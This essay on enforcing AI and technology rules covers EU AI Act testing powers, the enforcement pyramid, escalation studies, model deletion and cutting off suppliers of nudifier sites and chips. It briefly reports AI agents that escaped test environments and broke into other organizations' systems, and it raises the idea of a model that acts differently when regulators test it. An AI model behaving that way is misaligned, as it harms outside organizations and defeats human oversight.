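The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source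 code. It can fine providers that refuse access or give misleading answers, and it can order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the market.

Access to source code matters because of cases like Volkswagen's. Software that sorts requests into "regulator" and "customer" is hard to detect from the model's answers but may be obvious to anyone who reads the code. A separate rule in the code would be easier to find than a behavior the model learned in training, which would be spread across billions of numbers that people can't read directly.

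But a request for access must give reasons and set a deadline, so the provider knows that a test is coming, just as Volkswagen did. Neither article mentions surprise visits to a provider's offices. The Commission can test without warning by first buying access to the model as an ordinary customer, and then use its formal powers to demand an explanation of any differences.

Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may have little to enforce against older models until then. The duties also apply only to models placed on the market. A company that uses a powerful model only within its own laboratories may owe the Commission no documents about it, and officials cannot test the model through a customer account. An employee may then be the only person who can tell officials that something is wrong.

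## Escalating against those who persist

Suppose an inspection finds that the larger photo company received two letters about the ban on fake intimate images, that its lawyers discussed both, and that its app still has no filter. Another letter would be pointless, so the regulator has to decide how severe its next step should be and what to do if that fails too.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), and most later work on escalation starts from it. The pyramid's best-known version has six layers: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, license suspension, and permanent loss of the license. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up a layer when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it reforms. The layers get narrower towards the top because the regulator should need each one less often than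 the one below.

The regulator might next order the photo company to add a filter within two weeks, then fine it, then remove the app from the market. If the company adds the filter after the fine, the regulator goes back to advice and occasional checks.

A regulator needs several levels of penalty because it can seldom use a drastic one. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Stations know that nobody would accept that penalty for an ordinary violation. An AI authority that could only ban a general-purpose model would have the same problem, since a developer with thousands of hospitals and schools among its customers could neglect its paperwork with little risk of a ban.

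Raising penalties in small steps also makes delay expensive. A firm may gain by holding out even when compliance is cheap, because negotiation postpones the cost and may win concessions. Holding out is no longer profitable if every refusal brings a larger penalty.

Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to start with persuasion, partly because it costs little and partly because of what Braithwaite saw in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some nursing home managers spent money on following rules that nobody enforced, because they thought it was right. Threats insulted these managers and made them less cooperative. Others cared only about profit and took advantage of any regulator that never punished. Since the same manager could behave either way at different times, Ayres and Braithwaite advise against deciding in advance that someone can't be reformed.

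They also argue that when severe penalties are available, most cases can be resolved with the mildest measures. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers, such as closing a business, and hardly ever used them. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the study could not measure whether those regulators achieved more than the others. A regulator that never uses its strongest power may have frightened everyone into complying, or it may be too friendly with the industry.

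### Why a selfish firm might cooperate

The advice to cooperate first, punish defection and forgive reform comes from game theory. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used it to explain why a firm that cares only about money might cooperate with a regulator. His example draws loosely on two pollution cases in California. The firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the agency chooses whether to be flexible or to insist on every detail of the rules:

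| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency cuts pollution by 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm pays $3 million and pollution falls by 75 tons, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

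Now suppose they expect to deal with each other for ten years, and the agency plays "tit for tat". It is flexible in the first year, and in each later year it is strict only if the firm evaded the year before. With Scholz's figures, the firm's costs are:

| Firm's plan | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Comply every year | $20 million |
| Evade every year | $28 million |
| Evade every other year | $25 million |
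| Comply for nine years, then evade | $19 million |

Complying costs less than regularly evading the rules, even for a firm run purely for profit. But the last row shows that the firm has a reason to cheat once it knows its relationship with the regulator is about to end. Founders who expect to sell their start-up next year have that reason, and an offender beyond the regulator's reach has it from the start.

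The agency also has to notice the evasion, which the table assumes it does within a year. If it took five years, a firm that always evaded would pay $1 million a year for five years and then $3 million a year for the next five. The total is $20 million, the same as for an honest firm, so tit for tat can't replace inspections.

Forgiveness gives a firm a reason to start complying again after the agency has caught it. The firm pays $4 million in the first year, while the agency is still strict, and $2 million a year after that. If it keeps fighting, it pays $3 million a year, so complying is cheaper over three years or more. If the agency stayed strict forever, complying would cost $4 million every year and the firm would keep fighting.

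Careless firms complicate this because they defect without meaning to. If an agency punishes an accident as a betrayal, the firm may feel cheated and resist, and the two can get stuck in the bottom right corner of the first table. The pyramid reduces this risk because its first response to a violation is mild.

### Repeat violators in air pollution

The EPA can escalate against air polluters by designating plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections, higher fines and firm deadlines. A plant loses this status only after fixing every outstanding violation.

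*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated what this escalation achieves. The data in the working-paper version cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries between 2007 and 2013. About 88 percent of the plants were never out of compliance in the records, 7 percent were ordinary violators at some point, and 4 percent were high priority violators. Those proportions resemble a pyramid, though the records miss undetected violations.

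| Status of the plant | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine in a quarter | Chance that it invests in a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Ordinary violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

High priority violators might invest more only because their problems are worse. The researchers therefore built a mathematical model in which each plant weighs the cost of a repair against the inspections, fines and other burdens it expects if it waits. They chose the costs that best explained what plants had done, then changed the rules in the model.

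If the EPA fined all violators alike and collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To keep pollution at its actual level without escalation, the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. Escalation works better because repair costs differ between plants and the regulator can't see them. Plants with cheap repairs make them while fines are still low, and the threat of much higher fines leads the others to make repairs too.

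These figures come from a simulation and depend heavily on how much plants differ. In the working paper, when the researchers assumed all plants had the same costs, uniform fines raised the damage by only about 21 percent. The simulation also removed the other burdens of high priority status, such as damage to a plant's reputation, so the effect isn't due to fines alone. Making the escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators cut the damage by less than 3 percent.

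An AI authority could copy the principle cheaply by keeping a record of violations and treating a second one more severely than the first. But a small app company, unlike a refinery, can escape its record by closing and reopening under a new name, so the record would have to cover the people who run the company as well as the company itself.

### The steps an AI regulator could take

No single authority has all of the following powers, but each exists somewhere:

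| Step | Who can take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or warning | Any authority | Gives an evader more time |
| Order to fix the problem | European authorities; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Somebody has to check that the company obeys |
| Fine | European authorities; attorneys general in Texas, Colorado and California | May be smaller than the gain |
| Withdrawal from the market | European authorities | Harms customers who rely on the product |
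| Deletion of a model | The FTC, through orders and settlements | Copies may survive |
| Penalty for a manager | British financial regulators | May punish a scapegoat |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutors | Slow, and needs strong proof |

Several AI laws have gaps in the middle of their range of sanctions. California's SB 53, for example, relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The largest developers it covers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue. If the penalty didn't deter such a developer, the attorney general would have to look to other laws for a stronger measure.

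In 2005 the businessman Philip Hampton reviewed British regulators' inspections for the government and recommended fewer routine visits, more advice, and prompt, meaningful penalties for businesses that persistently break the rules. In *Regulatory Justice* (2006), the law professor Richard Macrory found that regulators relied too much on criminal prosecution, which was often out of proportion to the violation, and had little else to use when a warning failed. Parliament responded in 2008 with a law that lets ministers give regulators intermediate powers, such as administrative fines and orders to stop an activity.

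### Taking back the gain

One of Macrory's principles is that a penalty should aim to eliminate any financial gain from the violation. Like making violators hand back their savings after a cure period, this is fair to a careless firm, but it does not deter an evader, who may never be caught. Suppose a company saves 800,000 euros by breaking a rule, and authorities find only half of such violations. If they take back just the 800,000, an evader still expects to gain 400,000. To remove the expected gain, the authority would have to charge 800,000 divided by 0.5, or 1.6 million. It could take 800,000 from every violator it catches and another 800,000 only from those that broke the rule knowingly. In Europe, the cap on fines for small firms can rule out a penalty that large.

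Sometimes a violator gains a model rather than money. In 2021 the FTC, which protects American consumers, settled with the photo app maker Everalbum over allegations that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the photos it should not have kept, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. A year later, a weight-loss company that had collected children's data without proper consent had to delete the models built on that data and pay $1.5 million.

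The threat of deletion can deter a deliberate violator because a company that expects to lose a model gains nothing by training it unlawfully, whereas it might accept a fine to keep a valuable model. But deletion can be a disproportionate penalty. A developer that spends 10 million on a model and overlooks a 50,000 license would lose 200 times what it saved. An authority could first let a careless developer buy the license or retrain the model without the unlicensed data, and reserve deletion for developers who knew they were breaking the rules or who refuse to fix the violation. Deletion also achieves little against an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

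### Holding managers responsible

Heyes expected companies to avoid personal liability by writing job descriptions that make nobody responsible. British financial regulators address this by requiring firms to name in advance a senior manager responsible for each important area. If something goes wrong in that area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system, because he had not done enough to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier.

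A similar rule would suit companies that buy AI, and the test of reasonable steps would protect a manager who was careful but unlucky. The test is harder to apply to AI agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes people know the risks of what they do and can control them. An agent weakens both assumptions, so a named manager should answer for the choices people made about the agent, not for every unforeseeable action that followed.

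Managers who face personal penalties may also hide problems they would otherwise have reported. Prison is therefore best kept for people who lied to the regulator or continued after an order to stop.

### Punishing the careless or indulging the evader

A regulator that escalates too fast punishes careless firms, and one that escalates too slowly lets evaders continue. Let *p* be the chance that a violator is an evader, *F* the harm done by punishing a careless firm, and *E* the harm done by giving an evader another chance. Punishing now is the better choice if

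p × E > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (E + F)

Suppose a violator has ignored one letter and the chance that it is an evader is 35 percent, as in the earlier example. If the violation is a missing record, wrongly punishing a careless firm might be three times as bad as giving an evader another month. The regulator should punish only if the chance of evasion is above 3/(1 + 3), or 75 percent, so it should write again. If the violation is an app that undresses strangers, waiting might be nine times as bad as wrongly punishing. The threshold falls to 1/(9 + 1), or 10 percent, so the regulator should act at once.

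Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation addresses the objection that some harms are too grave or irreversible for a regulator to try a friendly first step. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a profit-seeking offender will deal with the regulator only once. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite calls starting at the bottom a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions.

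The regulator can also stop the harm first and decide on a fine once it has the evidence. Suspending the photo app protects the people in the photos, whether its makers were careless or broke the rules deliberately. If the regulator finds that the two friends knew nothing, it lifts the suspension when the filter works, and they have lost a few weeks of sales. Suspension is less suitable for a product that many people depend on, such as software that schedules hospital staff, because suspending it may do serious harm.

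### What the pyramid leaves out

In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), which draws on Australia's enforcement of its competition law, the legal scholar Christine Parker describes a political difficulty with severe penalties. A regulator needs them to deter companies that don't regard a violation as morally wrong, but those companies are the most likely to call them unfair. If the companies persuade politicians, the regulator may lose support and have to back down.

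Ayres and Braithwaite's partial answer is to bring in outsiders, such as consumer groups, who can push back. The regulator can also explain in public why the conduct is harmful, and choose carefully which case gets its first severe penalty. An AI authority should have little trouble defending a heavy fine on an app that makes fake nude images of strangers. Starting with a heavy fine for missing technical documentation would be much riskier.

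Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators should consider more than a firm's cooperation. They should also respond to the firm's attitudes, the institutions around it, how regulatory tools affect each other, whether their own methods are working, and how their priorities change. This is particularly important for careless firms. A small company may fail to comply three times because it doesn't understand what a bias audit is, and a regulator that looked only at its record would keep raising the fine. The better response is practical help or, if the company still can't run the system safely, an order to stop using it.

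The drawback of Baldwin and Black's approach is complexity. An inspector can remember a pyramid, and a company can predict what will happen if it refuses an order. A regulator that adjusts to five factors at once is harder to predict and easier to accuse of favoritism. A regulator could reasonably use the pyramid for ordinary cases and Baldwin and Black's list for a yearly review of whether the pyramid is working.

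*When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) proposes replacing the pyramid with a diamond. The added half encourages companies to do more than the law requires, which escalating punishments can't do. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) is skeptical of rewards because he thinks firms are likely to game them. For instance, an authority that rewarded developers for reporting few incidents would encourage them to overlook some. A reward for something the authority can check itself, such as passing an unannounced test, would be harder to game. Rewards may help careful companies improve, but they give evaders little reason to stop.

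There is less evidence for the order of the steps than for using several of them. Braithwaite cites a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found that combinations of measures deterred corporate crime more reliably than most single measures. The review supports having a range of penalties, but it doesn't show that persuasion should always come first.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

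In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), written for Axios, reported that the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Axios's unnamed source said each demand was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question other AI organizations and make executives testify, and later in October Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

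A demand for documents makes later steps possible, though it is not itself a penalty. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead it obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 without paying a fine, and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. That penalty was severe, but it came seven years after the order, which is a long time in the AI industry.

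Both companies are well suited to tit for tat, since regulators know who they are and will deal with them for years. To avoid discouraging disclosure, the FTC could concentrate on what each company did after its first incident. An agent's first escape may result from the company's carelessness, but a second escape through a hole the company already knew about is much closer to evasion.

The European Commission's AI Office has been asking both companies how they test and contain their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies, and that formal investigations could open within the month. The Commission can fine a provider for negligent violations as well as intentional ones. It can also take milder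 steps: before demanding changes to a model, it can open a formal dialogue with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding.

Constantin also reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission can't use even the lowest step for what happened in the laboratory. European authorities might then have to rely on national hacking laws, which generally require intent, and nobody at either company appears to have intended the break-ins.

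## Acting through suppliers when the offender is out of reach

Orders, fines and suspensions work only if somebody can be made to obey them, and nobody can find the operators of the anonymous website that sells undressed photos. But the operators depend on intermediaries, such as a host and a payment firm, and a regulator can reach most of those. A law can require intermediaries to check who their customers are and to stop serving offenders.

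A regulator could plan this in four steps:

1. List everything the offender has to get from somebody else.
2. For each item, find out how many firms supply it, and how much time and money the offender would need to replace a supplier.
3. Pick the items that are hardest to replace and whose suppliers can tell the offender from their lawful customers.
4. Put a duty on those suppliers, then watch where the offenders go next.

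Closing an offending website's bank account can cost its operators far more than shutting down its web address. Suppose the website earns 400,000 euros a year, or about 1,100 a day. If a regulator shuts down the address and the operators move to a new one within 19 hours, they lose about 900 euros. If the bank that handles their card payments closes their account, they might need five weeks to find another and lose 38,000. Banks that serve risky merchants also commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for up to six months to cover refunds and fines, so the operators could forfeit another 20,000. Losing the bank would then cost over sixty times as much as losing the address.

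### The banks behind spam

The holdback in that example comes from research on junk email. In 2011 computer scientists ordered medicines, copied software and fake luxury goods from websites advertised in spam, and asked their card issuer which bank had received each payment. Just three banks handled the payments for the sites advertised in over 95 percent of the spam. Some of the same researchers then studied what happens when somebody cuts off the payments (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012).

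Owners of drug and software brands had begun to place test orders with the sellers and complain to the card networks. The networks identified the bank behind each order and told it to act or face fines. Meanwhile, McCoy and colleagues were placing their own orders with 40 sales organizations, 25 for medicines and 15 for software, and 429 orders went through over two years. They could therefore see what each organization did after it stopped using an account:

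| What happened next | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order went through | 18% | 21% |

Nearly all accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The complaints forced sellers to change banks, which was expensive, but only a few more sellers stopped taking payments than would have without the complaints.

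Software was the exception. Orders stopped going through for 38 percent of the accounts that drew complaints, compared with 18 percent of the others. One large manufacturer had complained about every organization that sold copies of its software, and complained again whenever one of them found a new bank. Banks that expected trouble within weeks had no reason to accept these sellers. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs selling copied software had closed. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and those sellers mostly found new banks.

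The software figure rests on only 16 accounts with complaints. Some sellers had also learned to recognize and refuse test orders, so a failed order didn't always mean that the seller had lost its bank. But avoiding test orders was expensive. After one organization began to demand photo identification from new customers, an advertiser who worked for it complained that only about a tenth of his orders were being completed.

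Two software sellers kept their accounts by dropping the products of the company that had complained. They still sold copies of other companies' software, and only the owners of those brands could complain about it. An AI law should avoid this gap by letting a regulator or any victim report an offender to a supplier. Otherwise, a woman whose photo a website has altered to show her naked could not complain, because she owns no brand and has no contract with the website's bank.

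### Seizing attack-for-hire websites

Police have more often gone after web addresses. Attack-for-hire services charge a few dollars a month to flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 of these services. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) measured attack traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, and found that it fell only temporarily. One service soon reopened at a new address.

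Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale four years later. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, followed two rounds of seizures:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
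| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40 percent, for about six weeks at most | Minimal |

In the first round, 88 percent of the seized addresses were registered in the United States, where the companies that sell addresses cooperated with the police. In the second round, 69 percent were. The second round covered only 13 addresses, but the drop is what one would expect if operators were moving to less cooperative suppliers.

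Some operators gave up after the seizures, and the services that came back drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors at their new addresses than at their old ones. The 900 euros in the example above is therefore too low if customers can't find the new site. But about a quarter of the people who tried to reach a seized site also tried at least one other, and the number of attacks soon recovered, so a regulator that counted closed websites would have overestimated its success.

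The customers were easier to influence than the operators. Many wrongly believed that using such a service was legal, which makes them careless actors. Between December 2017 and June 2018, British police bought search advertisements that told people looking for these services that the attacks were a crime. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements ended. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the same research, argues that it would be a win if teenagers and gamers stopped using the services casually, even if committed criminals kept using them.

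### Cutting off an ingredient

Methamphetamine makers need certain chemicals, many of which also have lawful uses. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of those chemicals. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people who had been arrested fell by 55 percent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

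The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to theirs within eighteen. These effects still lasted much longer than those of the takedowns. Controlling a well-chosen ingredient can therefore reduce supply for a while, but the regulator has to keep looking for new sources.

States later restricted the sale of cold medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug, so supplies were probably coming from elsewhere. Reducing the number of laboratories may still be worthwhile because they are dangerous to neighbors.

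Ingredient controls have since become harder to apply. The think tank Brookings (2024) attributes this partly to the many substitute chemicals people can use to make synthetic drugs. AI regulators face the same problem whenever offenders can choose between several equally good models or hosts.

### Websites that make fake nude images

Services that undress people in photos depend on many suppliers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 such websites, which together had more than 40 million visitors a month.

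San Francisco began by pursuing the operators themselves. Its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the people behind 16 AI nudifier websites in August 2024 and later added others. In February 2026 he described real but slow progress to Mantzarlis in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). The city had served court papers on eight defendants, two of whom had settled, and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the websites had closed, at least in California. Chiu also wanted the technology companies that the websites rely on to do more.

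These companies are often well known. In 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 of the websites for Indicator, a publication about online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. This table sets out the main inputs, with a rough judgment of how hard each would be to replace:

| Input | What researchers found | How hard to replace |
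|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 sites | Easy if another host will accept the site |
| Login | 53 of 85 sites used Google's | Easy, since a site can issue its own passwords |
| Search engines | Source of 25 percent of visits to the ten largest sites | Hard, because few search engines matter |
| App stores | Searches still found such apps in March 2026 but not in June | Hard for an app, though its maker can open a website |
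| Card payments | Names of major payment firms appeared on dozens of sites | Hard in 2011, probably easier now |
| AI model | At least two sites used an open-weight model | Very easy, since anyone can download one |

Cutting off payments may no longer work as well as it did against spam. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the sites closely and found that card payments ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar checkout page, but her bank may have trouble telling what she is buying. A duty on banks alone would therefore miss many of these payments, so a regulator would also have to cover the firms that convert card payments into cryptocurrency.

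Acting through search engines looks more promising, but removing the sites from search results would leave most of their traffic in place at first. The ten largest sites had 161 million visits in three months. Search engines supplied 40 million of these, and more than half came from people who went directly to the address. Seizing the address stops the direct visitors, but they can search for the new one.

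The two measures should therefore work better together. Attack-for-hire services had almost disappeared from search results by the time Vu and colleagues wrote, after British police sent Google at least 25 removal requests. Nobody has yet measured the combined effect of both measures on websites that digitally undress people.

Suppliers can act quickly when they choose to. In March 2026, the institute easily found the apps in Google's and Apple's stores, although other researchers had already reported many of them to the companies. By June, the apps no longer appeared in the same searches.

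### The first day of the European ban

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still reachable in Germany and Italy, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

This is weak evidence about whether the ban will work, because the authorities had had only a few hours to enforce it. It is more telling that the websites still relied on mainstream suppliers such as Cloudflare and Google more than four months after the ban became law.

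Most of the websites asked users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo had consented. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten of them with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six produced a nude image for free. The test can't show a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people. The two journalists suggest that regulators either examine how the websites process photos or get legal permission to test them with real photos donated for the purpose. Such permission would also help suppliers check a customer before dropping it.

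Even the maximum fine, 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, does little to deter an operator whom nobody can find, so the European Commission also approached suppliers on the first day of the ban. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps on their services and what they were doing to prevent it.

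These are sensible companies to start with, since they are few, easy to find and hard for an offender to replace. Meta belongs on the list because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta had promised to act against them. The Commission's announcement mentions no questions to hosts or payment firms, which would be the next suppliers to ask if the websites lose search traffic and carry on.

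### Customer checks for computing power

Computing power is harder to replace than a web address. Few companies design the most advanced AI chips, so an AI developer that loses access to them can't quickly buy a substitute. A government can require chip sellers, and data centers that rent out chips, to check who their customers are and what they want the chips for.

American export controls long focused on sales, so Chinese AI labs could still use Nvidia's chips in data centers outside China without importing any. That was generally lawful, so those labs were customers rather than offenders. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot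 expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. By comparison, an attack-for-hire service recovered from losing its address in about a day.

Checks on rented computing power have a practical advantage over checks on chip sales, because a data center can cut off a customer the day it learns who the customer really is. A chip seller may not know where the chips are by then, since the first buyer can pass them on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

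Data centers still have to identify which customers are fronts for banned users. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, 20 of which are fronts. If its check catches 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, it will flag 18 fronts and about 200 innocent customers. Only about 8 percent of the flagged customers would be fronts, so cutting off everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent customers.

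Now suppose it checks only the 200 customers that rent enough computing power to train a large model, and all 20 fronts are among them. The same check flags 18 fronts and about four innocent customers, so 82 percent of those flagged are fronts. This is a good reason to limit the duty to large customers. But an evader could stay below the threshold, much as an employer could split its hiring to stay below a threshold of 1,000 rejected applicants. A lab could rent a little from each of several data centers, and none of them would see the total unless they reported large customers to a common authority.

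### Suppliers that block too much

A supplier usually earns very little from any one offender, so it is much easier to deter than the offender. Suppose a host makes 3,000 euros a year in profit from the anonymous website. A 10 percent chance of a 50,000 euro fine is an expected penalty of 5,000 euros, which is enough to make the host drop the site. The operators, who earn 400,000 euros, would ignore a threat of that size even if it could reach them.

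But the host earns just as little from a lawful customer it has doubts about. If *x* is the chance that a customer is an offender, the host will drop the customer when

x × 5,000 > 3,000, which is the same as x > 60 percent

If the legislature raises the fine to 500,000, the expected penalty becomes 50,000 and the threshold falls to 6 percent. The host would then drop a dermatology clinic or a lingerie shop over a 10 percent suspicion. Even a well-designed fine has this effect if it is large compared with what the customer is worth.

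A legislature can give suppliers less reason to drop customers on suspicion by penalizing them for ignoring an official notice about a particular customer, rather than for having served an offender. The customer should be able to appeal quickly, and the authority should have to withdraw a mistaken notice. However, the authority must then find the offenders itself, and a site can move before the notice is issued. One compromise is for the authority to accept reports from victims and researchers, check them within a day or two, and let a notice cover obvious copies of the same site.

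Acting through suppliers that everyone depends on requires more care. If an app store wrongly removes a photo app, its maker can still sell it on a website. But if all the banks refuse the maker's payments because they share one blacklist, the maker may go out of business before anyone hears its appeal.

### Suppliers that don't look

All of this depends on suppliers doing their checks, and the best test of whether they do had discouraging results. Criminals use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide who owns money or equipment. International rules require the agents who set up these companies to establish who the real owner is. Researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 of these agents in 180 countries, asking to set up a company confidentially. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that agents failed to ask for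 proper identification in 48 percent of the replies and asked for none at all in 22 percent.

In the United States, nine of 1,722 agents asked for proper identification. Anonymous companies were about three times as hard to obtain in tax havens as in rich countries. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries. The cost of checking therefore can't be the main obstacle.

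The emails also offer some evidence of why the agents failed. Reminding them of the international rules made no significant difference, which is hard to explain if ignorance was the main cause. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made agents less likely to ask for full identification, which looks more like evasion. But the experiment couldn't measure motives, and most emails got no reply, perhaps because agents were cautious or had too many emails to answer.

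In 2020 and 2021, after governments had tightened the rules, the researchers repeated the exercise with more than 6,000 agents. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found no improvement and possibly a decline. However, the researchers link the tax havens' better results in the first round to stricter laws, which other governments had pressed the havens to adopt. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that in a later test many banks and other intermediaries still accepted customers who posed a high risk of financial crime.

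When a company buys from a chip seller or data center, a supplier that checks only the company's registration may learn no more than a name that a formation agent accepted without asking who was behind the company. The supplier would do better to check who owns the company, where the machines will be, and whether the size of the order makes sense for its business.

A regulator can treat careless and evasive suppliers like other violators, sending a notice first and fining a host that keeps serving a site after several notices. To find suppliers that only pretend to check, it can do what the researchers did and email a random sample while posing as customers. Thousands of these emails cost little compared with inspections.

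If a supplier is also out of reach, such as a host in a country that ignores foreign requests, the regulator can turn to the companies that supplier depends on. Card networks, for example, threatened to fine the banks that handled payments for the spammers, and many of those banks were in countries where American courts had little influence. But each step up the chain affects more lawful customers, and eventually the regulator runs out of suppliers. An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer and shares the images privately may need only electricity and an internet connection.

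## Limiting the harm that remains

Opponents of new AI rules often point to offenders whom no supplier can cut off, such as a man who makes fake nude images on his own computer.

### The objection that only the law-abiding comply

A familiar argument from debates about gun control is that criminals ignore the law, so a new rule burdens only people who were harmless anyway. Suppose 1,000 developers offer image tools, and ten of them, all beyond the reach of enforcement, cause all the harm. A law requires every developer to spend 2,000 euros a year on safety tests. The 990 harmless developers spend almost 2 million euros a year in total, the other ten spend nothing, and the harm stays the same.

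The rule could even make things worse. If a government bans models that can find security flaws, security firms lose a useful tool while criminals keep their copies. Fraud, hacking and blackmail are already crimes, so the objector would rather pay for more police.

Somebody who is willing to risk prison for fraud won't fill in a compliance form, and a duty on a person nobody can reach changes little. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 provides some evidence on whether the law can affect deliberate violators. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for such images, announced that it was closing.

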